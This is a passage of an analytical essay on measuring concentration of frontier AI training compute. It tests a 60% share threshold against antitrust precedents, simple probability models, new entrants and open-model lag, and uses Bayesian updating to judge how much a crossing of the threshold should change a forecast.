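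Patel expects it to happen sooner. He estimates that the two companies are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% of what is added in 2027. New chips do several times as much work per watt as old ones, so power figures understate the compute gained by whoever gets the newest chips. If nothing interrupts the trend, he thinks the pair will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, had projected a 15% to 20% share for the largest two or three companies at the end of 2027.

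Patel says this is because the two laboratories can outbid everyone else. He says compute costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. A company that earns only slightly more than its chips cost would make more by renting them to Anthropic.

But that advantage doesn't help either leader against the other. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic earn similar amounts from each chip, each can match the other's bids, and they end up dividing what everyone else gives up. The table shows what that would do to their shares of frontier capacity:

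| Combined share of the two | OpenAI's share at the end-2025 ratio | Each one's share if equal | Lead needed for one to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (end of 2025) | 28% | 24% | Impossible |
| 80% | 48% | 40% | More than 3 to 1 |
| 100% | 59% | 50% | More than 1.5 to 1 |

OpenAI had 1.46 times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, down from about 1.8 times a year earlier. If only these two developers remained and that ratio held, OpenAI would have 59% of the total, just below the 60% red line. The forecast of distributed development requires at least three organisations that can build near the frontier, so it would have failed before OpenAI crossed the red line.

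One of the two would be more likely to cross 60 percent if it earned more per chip than the other. Better models would let it charge more, buy more chips and train still better models, and the cycle could strengthen if its AI also sped up its research. Patel and his host, Dwarkesh Patel, could not settle whether anything would counteract these pressures towards centralisation.

The pair may also never reach that share. Patel doubts that they could buy 70% to 80% of the compute added in 2028 at close to current prices, or that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them so much. He also thinks safety rules could hold back their best models and reduce what they earn per megawatt, which would make it harder for them to outbid others.

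Epoch AI's illustration depends on compute in the rest of the world growing more slowly than the two leaders' compute. In May, Epoch expected the largest cloud companies to keep raising capital spending by about 70% a year. In the third quarter of 2026, spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft was 118% higher than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. Some of that money pays for higher prices, and some of the chips will go to OpenAI and Anthropic. But if the world's supply grows as fast as the two leaders' capacity, their combined share stops rising.

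Developers could also run short of money. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion in its latest funding round but had hoped for $30 billion. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, denied that the company had scaled back its ambitions and said its business had grown 70% in a single quarter. If only one of the two leaders had trouble raising money, the other could buy the chips it gave up and would be more likely to cross 60 percent.

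## Why 60 percent, and why two quarters?

A developer with 60% of frontier training compute has 1.5 times as much as all its rivals combined. Its lead over any one rival depends on how many share the other 40%. If four rivals split it equally, the developer has six times as much as each.

Training compute grows so fast that even large ratios correspond to fairly short delays. Epoch AI put the growth in compute for the largest language-model runs at four- to fivefold a year in May 2026. Taking 4.5 as the middle of that range:

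lead in months = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(4.5)

| Rivals of a leader with 60% | Leader's compute ÷ each rival's | Lead if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Lead if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 40% | 1.5 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Two with 20% | 3 | 9 months | 19 months |
| Three with 13.3% | 4.5 | 12 months | 26 months |
| Four with 10% | 6 | 14 months | 31 months |

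The last column matters because growth may slow. Epoch AI points out that once OpenAI and Anthropic have taken over most of the chips other companies now use, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. A 60% share would then mean a longer lead than it does today, and would be easier to reach because the two companies would have fewer competitors.

The forecast under test requires three organisations that can each match the best model of a year earlier. If compute were all that mattered, two rivals would each need at least 1/4.5 of the leader's compute. If the leader has 60% of the total, that is 13.3% each, and the remaining 40% is enough for three such rivals. Development can therefore remain distributed even when one developer crosses the 60% line.

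The forecast can't hold if one developer's share exceeds about 69%, because the remaining 31% isn't enough for two rivals to be within a year of the leader. If better methods halve the compute needed to match last year's model, the limit rises to 82%. A threshold derived from the forecast would therefore be higher than 60%. The best argument for 60% is that it gives some warning before the forecast has to fail.

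A 60 percent threshold would give no such notice if two developers pulled ahead together. Each could hold 48% of the compute while a third developer had 4% and was about 20 months behind.

### Market shares in competition law

Courts and regulators chose thresholds like this one long before AI forecasters did. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a market share of over 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 33% certainly was not, and that it was "doubtful whether sixty or sixty-four percent would be enough".

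All three figures described Alcoa in the same market. The trial judge got 33% by counting recycled aluminium as competition and leaving out the metal that Alcoa made into products itself. Including that metal raised Alcoa's share to 64%. Then excluding recycled aluminium raised it to over 90%, the figure Hand accepted. He reasoned that Alcoa had originally made the recycled metal and could consider its eventual return to the market when deciding how much to produce.

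Hand gave no calculation for his doubt about 60%. His main concern was control over prices. A very large producer can raise its price because small producers need time to expand, and it can often stop them from expanding. A developer with 60% of training compute may drive up the price of chips, but it has no comparable control over what its rivals build. Still, how quickly rivals could expand matters for AI too. Hand's treatment of recycled metal is also relevant, because a laboratory that trains its models on a leader's outputs looks like a competitor, but the leader partly controls how well it can do. Hand also suggested that Congress might prefer many small producers for social reasons, whatever the effect on prices. That is closer to why people care about distributed AI development.

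The European Court of Justice accepted a lower share in *AKZO v Commission* (1991). AKZO made organic peroxides, chemicals used to produce plastics, and had threatened to sell at a loss to drive a smaller company out of the plastics business. The Court held that a market share of 50%, which AKZO had, is in itself evidence of a dominant position, except in unusual circumstances.

Besides that number, the Court considered that AKZO's share had stayed at about 50% from 1979 to 1982, and it cited the company's marketing organisation and technical knowledge as further signs of strength. A summary of EU case law from the Freie Universität Berlin quotes an earlier judgment that links market power to holding a very large share for some time. According to the same summary, the Court has also found companies with shares between 40% and 50% to be dominant.

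The red line could usefully copy the form of the European test, in which a large share counts as evidence but can be outweighed by other facts. The test's time period is harder to copy, because training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would increase about 400-fold in four years. A forecaster who waited that long would learn of a crossing far too late.

### The HHI test

American merger policy uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. It ranges from almost zero for many tiny companies to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under *Guideline 1* of the Justice Department's 2023 Merger Guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption, but the further the figures are above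 the thresholds, the stronger their evidence must be. A similar sliding standard would suit the red line, since a 90% share should count for more than a 61% share.

These tests appear to still be in force. In *Merger Guidelines*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson (2025) told his staff to use the 2023 guidelines until the agencies adopted revisions. The Justice Department's antitrust division said it would use them "until further notice". Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's newsletter for the third quarter, still treats the guidelines as current.

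For the capacity shares of the five large American laboratories at the end of 2025, the index is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

By the American standard, this is a highly concentrated market, although no laboratory's share reaches half of the 60% threshold. But five equal companies would already score 2,000, so the result mostly reflects the inclusion of only five laboratories. If Chinese laboratories had used all the compute that Chinese companies owned at the time, adding them would lower the index to between about 1,680 and 1,840, depending on how many laboratories shared it. That might put the market below the American threshold for high concentration.

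The threshold has also changed. The Justice Department introduced the 1,800 figure in 1982. In 2010 the department and the Federal Trade Commission raised the level for presuming a merger illegal to 2,500, provided the merger increased the index by more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They returned to 1,800 in 2023, so an index of 2,200 would have been below the threshold in 2015 but is above it now. The agencies cited experience and evidence since 2010, but the note explaining the change does not describe that evidence.

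The 30% test comes from a bank merger that the Supreme Court considered in 1963. The Court said that 30% was clearly large enough to be dangerous, without trying to find the smallest share that would be. That reasoning applies to mergers because they permanently remove a competitor, but it doesn't apply to a developer that reaches 30% by growing, since two others could be just as large.

The HHI has one advantage over the red line, because it captures concentration split between two developers. If each had 50%, the index would be 5,000, though neither would cross 60%. But the HHI is a poor guide to how far ahead the leader is. It is 5,200 when a leader with 60% has one rival and 4,000 when the leader has four equal rivals, even though the lead is 3 months in the first case and 14 months in the second.

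Counting competitors would be simpler. The Justice Department says regulators may count significant competitors instead of calculating the HHI, particularly when shares are hard to measure or when a gap separates the main companies from the small ones. Both could easily be true of frontier AI. The red line could treat a developer as a significant competitor if the leader has at most 4.5 times its compute. All five laboratories met that standard for capacity at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If fewer than three significant competitors remained, including the leader, that would count against the forecast whatever the largest share was.

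### Bitcoin and export controls

Bitcoin has a threshold that follows from how the system works. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and the network accepts the version with the most computation behind it. Anyone with more than half of the computing power can eventually outpace everyone else, which lets them reverse their own payments or block other people's. In June 2014, GHash.io, a pool of many miners, reportedly passed half briefly.

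Nothing comparable happens when an AI developer passes 50% or 60%. Its rivals' models work as well as before, and the rivals can keep training. Waiting for a second quarter also makes more sense for AI than for Bitcoin. A developer gains from its compute only over the months it takes to train a model, while an attacker with a majority of Bitcoin's computing power could do serious damage within hours.

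The percentage limits in the US government's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 applied to each company's own total compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a trusted company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a list of allied countries and had to keep less than 7% in any one country off the list. TrendForce, citing the think tank CSIS, adds that American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

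The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial* (2025) gave national security and foreign policy as the reasons for the rule. Those reasons concern where chips are, not how many developers there are. A company that owned every AI chip in the world could have complied with the rule by keeping them all in America.

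The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding the rule two days before companies had to start complying (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields had found it unclear how the government would implement the limits on computing power, which suggests that regulators with legal powers also struggle to turn a share of compute into a workable test.

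None of these precedents supports 60% in particular. The European figure of 50% is the closest in purpose, and Hand doubted that 60% was enough.

### What the second quarter buys

Developers finish large training runs at irregular intervals, so one developer can account for most of a quarter's frontier training compute by chance. Requiring a second quarter is meant to filter out these cases, and a simple model shows how well it does.

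Suppose five laboratories train runs of equal size, and each laboratory has an independent one-in-four chance of finishing a run in any quarter. Each run counts entirely in the quarter when it ends. A laboratory then exceeds 60% only if it is the only one to finish a run that quarter, because if two finish, each has 50%.

1. The chance that a particular laboratory finishes a run and the other four do not is 0.25 × 0.75⁴, or 7.9%. For any of the five, it is 39.6%.
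2. The chance that at least one laboratory finishes a run is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76.3%.
3. One laboratory therefore holds 100% in 39.6 ÷ 76.3, or 52%, of the quarters that have any run.
4. The chance that the same laboratory is alone in two consecutive quarters is 5 × 0.079², or 3.1%. Both quarters have at least one run 58.2% of the time, so this happens in about 5% of such pairs.

Requiring a second quarter cuts false alarms from 52% to 5%. But the forecaster checks a new pair of quarters every three months, so the probability of at least one false crossing rises to about 44% over five years, even though all five laboratories are equal throughout.

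The result depends heavily on how often laboratories finish large runs. If each had a one-in-two chance every quarter, the figures would be 16% for one quarter and 0.5% for two. Unlike in the model, a real laboratory that has just finished a very large run may need months before it can finish another, which makes two in a row less likely. But real runs also vary in size, so one enormous run can exceed 60% even in a quarter when others finish too.

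Requiring a second quarter can also miss a real leader. Suppose one laboratory's training runs are ten times as large as those of each of its four rivals, and each of the five laboratories has a one-in-four chance of finishing a run in any given quarter. The leader has 71% of all training compute in the long run and is about 18 months ahead. Yet it crosses the red line in only 11% of the pairs of quarters in which at least one laboratory finishes a run in each quarter, because the leader itself has to finish a run in both.

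The full rule described earlier reduces this problem by splitting every run between two quarters. A single large run can then count toward both quarters, and the rule catches the leader 33% of the time. But a run that is large only by chance can also count toward both, so false alarms among equal laboratories rise from 5% to 9%.

### Longer periods and averages

The table compares these rules with some alternatives. The percentages refer to periods with enough runs to calculate a share. The last column gives the time from the start of the crossing to the result, including the nine-month wait for data.

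| Rule | False alarms with five equal laboratories | Chance of catching the tenfold leader | Months to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% in one quarter | 52% | 33% | 12 |
| Two quarters in a row | 5% | 11% | 15 |
| Two in a row, with each run split | 9% | 33% | 15 |
| Four quarters in a row | 0.06% | 1% | 21 |
| Total over four quarters | 11% | 65% | 12–21 |
| Total over four quarters, at least four runs | 2% | 71% | 12–21 |

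Requiring four consecutive quarters eliminates nearly all false alarms, but it also almost never detects the leader. Adding up compute over four quarters works much better because the leader no longer has to finish a run every quarter. This is the same as averaging the four quarterly shares, weighted by compute.

The plain four-quarter total still produces false alarms in 11% of periods, mostly when laboratories have finished very few runs. If only three runs finish in a year and one laboratory trained two of them, its share is 67%. Requiring at least four runs removes most of these cases. The forecaster then gets no reading in about 23% of periods, but the remaining readings have lower rates of both kinds of error than the two-quarter rule.

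The main disadvantage of a yearly total is delay. If a leader's share rose gradually or its first big run came late in the year, the total might not pass 60% until the fourth quarter, six months after the two-quarter rule could have applied. Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year grows about 46% in a quarter. A developer with 60% has 50% more compute than a single rival with the other 40%, so each quarter of delay is about as long as its lead.

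For someone forecasting the state of AI development in 2030, the greater accuracy of the four-quarter total is probably worth waiting an extra six months. A forecaster choosing a rule today should prefer that total, with at least four runs. Those who keep the two-quarter rule could use it as an early warning and the four-quarter total as confirmation, but they should decide beforehand which of the two counts as crossing the red line.

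### A lower level for early warning

Lowering the threshold for final training runs doesn't work for a forecaster who also wants a warning before anyone reaches 60%. In the model with five equal laboratories, a threshold of 40% for two consecutive quarters would produce a false alarm in 28% of pairs of quarters, because a laboratory would cross it by finishing a run in both quarters if no more than one other laboratory finished a run in each quarter.

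Capacity is a better basis for early warning because data centres take time to build and shares of capacity change more slowly. Suppose the warning comes when one laboratory reaches 40% of the five laboratories' combined capacity. If its annual growth factor is twice that of its rivals, it will take another 14 months to reach 60%. If its capacity grows fourfold a year and theirs grows threefold, it will take almost three years.

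Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 came out nine months later, so some of that time will pass before anyone knows. In the faster case, that leaves about five months before the leader's capacity passes 60%, and at least 20 months before the two-quarter rule could give a result for training runs. A large rental contract could shorten the notice by moving a whole data centre's capacity at once. A false warning does little harm if it only prompts the forecaster to look more closely at what the other laboratories are training.

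## How should new entrants change the reading?

Suppose developer A has 62 units of frontier training compute in a quarter, B has 25 and C has 13. A's share is 62%, which is over the red line. Then D, a new developer, finishes a training run of 5 units. The total rises to 105 and A's share falls to 59%, so A is no longer over the line, even though its lead over B and C hasn't changed.

| | Without D | With D |
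|---|---|---|
| A's share | 62% | 59% |
| B's share | 25% | 24% |
| C's share | 13% | 12% |
| D's share | – | 5% |
| A's compute ÷ B's | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A's compute ÷ C's | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If the leader's share is s, newcomers can bring it back down to 60% by adding compute equal to (s ÷ 0.6 − 1) times the existing total. That is 3.3% of the existing total for a leader with a 62% share, 8.3% for one with 65%, and 17% for one with 70%.

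This is mainly a problem when the leader's share is only slightly above the 60% line. To pull a 70% leader back to 60%, a single entrant would need about a quarter of the leader's compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that would put the entrant less than a year behind. When the leader's share is below about 69%, an entrant more than a year behind can cancel the crossing. D, for example, has a twelfth of A's compute and is about 20 months behind.

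The cut-off at a tenth of the largest run removes some of these cases. It would exclude D if A used all 62 units in one run and had already released a model of that size, but not if A split them across three or four smaller runs.

### Four tests for an entrant

Because the forecast is about lasting, independent developers, an entrant could count once it passes four tests:

- It has released a model whose final training run was above the cut-off. Money raised and chips ordered do not show that a company can train anything.
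- It has done so again within 18 months. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a developer that matched the leader once and then stood still would fall to a tenth of the leader's compute in about that time.
- It has the chips for its next run, either its own or under a contract that the supplier cannot end within a year. A developer that lost its chips might need that long to replace them.
- The leader does not control it, supply its chips or provide the weights it builds on. Otherwise the leader could remove it from the count at will.

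The thresholds of 18 months and one year are judgement calls, but the forecaster should fix them before the entrant appears.

### xAI built a cluster, DeepSeek did without one

Elon Musk's xAI shows how fast a company with enough money could once enter. According to Fortune (2024), Musk founded xAI in July 2023 and switched on its Colossus data centre around the start of September 2024, with 100,000 H100s, more than any other single AI cluster. Construction took 122 days. R&D World reports that xAI had trained its previous model, Grok 2, on 8,000 GPUs, and that it doubled Colossus, which is housed in a former Electrolux factory, to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. With Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI passed all four tests within about two years of its founding.

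Copying xAI has become much more expensive. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) puts a frontier training system at $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024, $7 billion to $11 billion in 2025, and $35 billion to $45 billion in 2026. The 2026 system needs a gigawatt of power and liquid cooling, so a builder can't just install the chips in an old factory. Construction takes at least nine months, and installing the hardware takes another two or three. The essay found only five companies that had frontier compute and were also trying to build AGI, and no other contender for 2026. Renting makes entry cheaper, but an entrant has to outbid OpenAI and Anthropic for the chips.

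An entrant can also stop competing. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and the commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #196* in November 2026 that SpaceX should probably give up and supply compute instead. The tests therefore have to remove developers as well as add them, so a developer with no qualifying run for 18 months leaves the count.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the frontier with far less documented compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, released in December 2024, and 4 × 10^24 for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. R1 appeared four months after the preview of o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 still did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning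 tasks. But Meta's Llama-3-405B had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same benchmark.

DeepSeek's training compute has since grown more slowly than the frontier's. Its V4-Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3 sixteen months earlier. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest runs would have grown more than sevenfold in that time. V4-Pro used about 2% of Grok 4's compute, which is about a fifth of the cut-off.

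Yet DeepSeek's models are much better than that suggests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one figure. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025, and Grok 4, with about 120 times the training compute, had scored 147.4 in July. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only just above a tenth of Grok 4's. (Adding that estimate to the documented total for early 2025 would provide only a fifth of what xAI's rivals needed to keep it below 60%.)

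Three other Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, released models in April 2026 that scored 151.6, 150.2 and 149.9. These scores are about the same as that of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, though each is uncertain by several points. All three appear to meet the forecast's condition of matching the best model from a year earlier, and the available compute figures for their recent models are far below the cut-off. The forecaster should therefore keep a separate list of developers that match last year's best model, regardless of how much compute they used. Their training runs are too small to change the compute shares much, but their results are direct evidence about the forecast.

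### The entrants of 2025 and 2026

Reflection AI is the most advanced recent American entrant. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it raised $2 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. It announced its model Beam on 5 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026), the company says Beam does about as well on reasoning tests as GLM-5.2, a leading open model from Z.ai. The Daily Upside places Beam slightly behind the best Chinese models.

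Reflection rents its chips. *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026) describes a contract for Nvidia's newest chips, which was Reflection's second large deal in a month. Reflection also has a deal with SpaceX. At $1.30 to $2 per H100e-hour, $1 billion would buy enough computing for one or two training runs of Grok 4's size if Reflection used it for nothing else. If Reflection spent a tenth of the money on final training runs, roughly the share OpenAI spent in 2024, it could manage about 10^26 FLOP, or a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. That would pass a cut-off based on Grok 4, but perhaps not one based on models the leaders have trained since.

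Thinking Machines Lab (2026) has announced an agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of its next-generation Vera Rubin systems. That is as much power as *Musings* gives for a 2026 frontier system, but the companies aim to start deployment in early 2027.

| Entrant | Run above the cut-off | Second run | Secure chips | Independent of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, its own | Yes |
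| DeepSeek | No, a fifth of it | No | Doubtful, because of export controls | Disputed |
| Moonshot | No, about a ninth of it | No | Doubtful, for the same reason | Disputed |
| Reflection | Apparently no published figure | Not yet | Rented, terms unclear | Apparently |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Apparently no published figure | Not yet | Due from 2027 | Apparently |

Of the new entrants, only xAI passes. The DeepSeek entry uses V4-Pro and the Moonshot entry uses Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 sets the cut-off. "Disputed" refers to Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs.

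Money alone won't close the gap soon. The Daily Upside cites reports that DeepSeek is close to raising at least 80 billion yuan, about $12 billion, and that Moonshot's latest funding valued it at $50 billion. The $12 billion would have paid for a frontier system in 2025 but would cover only about a third of one in 2026, and export controls restrict which chips DeepSeek can buy. Nvidia has invested in both Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab. It has good reason to want more customers, so its investment probably helps entry, but it also makes two of the new entrants dependent on the same company.

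### More entrants and a narrower frontier

The number of capable developers can grow while fewer of them compete for first place. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain this with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance falls because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

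As training costs fall, more developers can afford any given capability (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model (the performance effect). The largest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread to other developers.

Some of the paper's figures give a sense of the speed. It cites estimates that AI chips double their operations per dollar about every two years, and that the compute needed for a given image-classification result halves every nine months. Together these cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion at first and costs fall at that rate:

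- A laboratory that spends $1 billion has the capability immediately.
- A company that spends $100 million has it after 1.8 years.
- A university group with $1 million has it after 5.4 years.

By the time the university group reaches the capability, the laboratory's unchanged budget buys the equivalent of 1,000 times as much training as it did at the start. Three developers now have the capability instead of one, but the laboratory's lead over the company is still 1.8 years.

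In the model, everyone's spending stays constant and everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the largest spenders have raised their budgets faster than others and may keep their advances private, both of which widen the gap. If the laboratory in the example doubled its spending every year and the company did not, after five years the company would match only what the laboratory could do almost three years earlier.

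The leading developer's advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, a performance ceiling that left little for a larger budget to improve. No such ceiling is visible yet for general-purpose models, so a forecaster should expect developers to keep entering below the frontier whether or not the frontier is becoming concentrated.

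### Catching up by imitation

The model also assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete if it can learn from others. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Any technique that helps both sides equally leaves the gap at tenfold, so only advantages that help the laboratory with less compute more can close it.

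Better research is unlikely to make up for a new entrant's lack of compute. A shortage of chips pushes poorer laboratories towards efficient methods, and DeepSeek has invented several. But testing ideas takes compute, and richer laboratories can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying published or leaked ideas helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of o1. But the copier then has to train a new model, which might take another three months, and the leaders can copy back. MiniMax and Z.ai have also still had to pay for experiments, despite copying.

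Training on a rival's outputs offers the clearest advantage, and it takes surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller models benefit less. R1 scored 71.5% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the method can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

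A tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of about 18 months if nothing else matters. If imitation reduced the compute needed fivefold, the lag would fall to between five and six months. This is close to the lag researchers observe, but shared progress in algorithms also shortens the lag, so the agreement doesn't prove that imitation is responsible.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025.

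The four-month estimate is generous to open models. The method counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If its central score must be higher, the estimated lag is six months. The average gap in ECI was 8 points, and OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

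More recent measurements cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (September). AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, but did not estimate the gap in months.

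All these lags are shorter than the year the forecast allows, but they describe only the best open model, and the forecast requires three organisations. The April scores for Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are more useful here because they come from separate companies.

### Do dependent followers count?

Someone who expects concentration can argue that these followers are weak evidence against it. If they stay close by training on the leaders' outputs, their progress depends largely on the leaders. A leader could reserve its best models for its own researchers, leaving followers nothing new to learn from. Without imitation to reduce the compute it needs, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute might be up to 18 months behind and fail the forecast's one-year test. The leader's own AI might also speed up its research, widening the gap further.

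Someone who expects distributed development can reply that the followers have abilities of their own. They trained their models, they know how to do it again, and nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If Anthropic's accusation is right, they also used text from its models without permission. Text from a rival's model also cannot teach everything. Epoch AI expects laboratories to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build models that reason well across many kinds of task, and a company that has built the systems for this keeps them if it loses access to a rival's model. *Musings* argues that even if Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised $2 billion, found an important new method, the idea might leak before the company could build enough compute to exploit it. Such leaks also make it hard for a dominant developer to stay ahead on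 ideas alone.

Whether followers can keep up depends largely on how many developers remain worth copying. If A closed its models, followers could still learn from B, which in the opening example is only about seven months behind A, so a follower that can learn from any frontier developer is safer than one that depends on A. The forecaster can reasonably count both followers as evidence that development is distributed today, but should be much less confident that the one that depends on A will still be near the frontier in 2030. The followers' lag after a leader restricts access would be especially informative, because it would show how much of their progress was their own.

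### Report the share twice

The forecaster should publish two versions of the leader's share. One includes every developer with a run above the cut-off, and the other leaves out entrants that have not yet passed all four tests. The forecaster should also publish the ratio of the leader's compute to that of each of its two nearest rivals, since a small newcomer can't change those ratios.

The leader's share, calculated without unproven entrants, should decide whether it has crossed the line. In the opening example, A would be over the line at 62%, with a note that counting D lowers A's share to 59%. If D passed the tests a year later, it would count from that quarter onwards, and the earlier reading would stand. This rule makes crossings slightly more likely while a serious entrant is still proving itself, but counting unproven entrants would let any company with one moderately large training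 run cancel a crossing.

Departures need no such waiting period when a developer announces that it has stopped training frontier models. If C stopped, A's share of the remaining compute would rise from 62% to 71% without any new chips, and only two of the three organisations in the forecast would be left.

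## How much should a crossing change one's mind?

It depends on how much likelier a crossing is if AI development is concentrating than if it is staying distributed. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The forecaster turns their confidence in distributed development into odds and divides by that ratio:

odds after a crossing = odds before ÷ likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in distributed development (odds of 4 to 1). They put the chance of a crossing by the end of 2030 at 0.5 if the forecast is wrong and 0.05 if it is right.

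1. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10.
2. A crossing cuts the odds from 4 to 0.4.
3. Odds of 0.4 are a probability of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%.

If the published data are poor, the chance of an apparent crossing in a distributed world might be 0.2 instead of 0.05. The ratio then falls to 2.5, and a crossing lowers the forecaster's confidence only to 62%.

If 2030 ends without a crossing, confidence that AI development is distributed rises much less than a crossing would have lowered it. With the original figures, the chance of no crossing is 0.95 in a distributed world and 0.5 in a concentrating one. The odds of a distributed world therefore rise by a factor of 1.9, which raises confidence from 80% to 88%.

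| Confidence beforehand | After a crossing, good data | After a crossing, poor data | No crossing by 2030, good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 66% |
| 80% | 29% | 62% | 88% |
| 95% | 66% | 88% | 97% |

These probabilities are invented, and a false-crossing rate as low as 0.05 is hard to achieve. In the earlier model of five equal laboratories, the simple two-quarter rule gave at least one false crossing in about 44% of five-year periods. With 0.44 in place of 0.05, a crossing would lower confidence only from 80% to 78%, a change too small to justify much effort in measuring it.

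The forecaster also shouldn't divide the odds by ten again if the leader is still above 60% a quarter later. Both results come mostly from the same training runs and have mostly the same gaps in the data. Treating them as independent would take the forecaster from 29% to 4% on very little new information.

### How large a lead does compute buy?

A crossing is only evidence of concentration if more compute gives a developer better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's work to estimate how strongly scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) respond to training compute. Their figure implies that:

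gap in ECI points = 6.5 × ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute)

Ten times the compute is therefore worth about 15 points, if both developers use equally good methods. For a leader with 60% of training compute, the formula gives:

| Rivals | Leader's compute ÷ each rival's | Expected gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| One with 40% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Two with 20% | 3 | 7.1 |
| Three with 13.3% | 4.5 | 9.8 |
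| Four with 10% | 6 | 11.6 |

OpenAI gained about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the last gap equals almost a year of progress at that rate. The estimate based only on compute growth gave a longer lead, 14 months, because it left out the better methods that also help rivals catch up. The gap in the first row would be hard to detect, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5's score alone runs from 147 to 156.

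### Could compute limit automated research?

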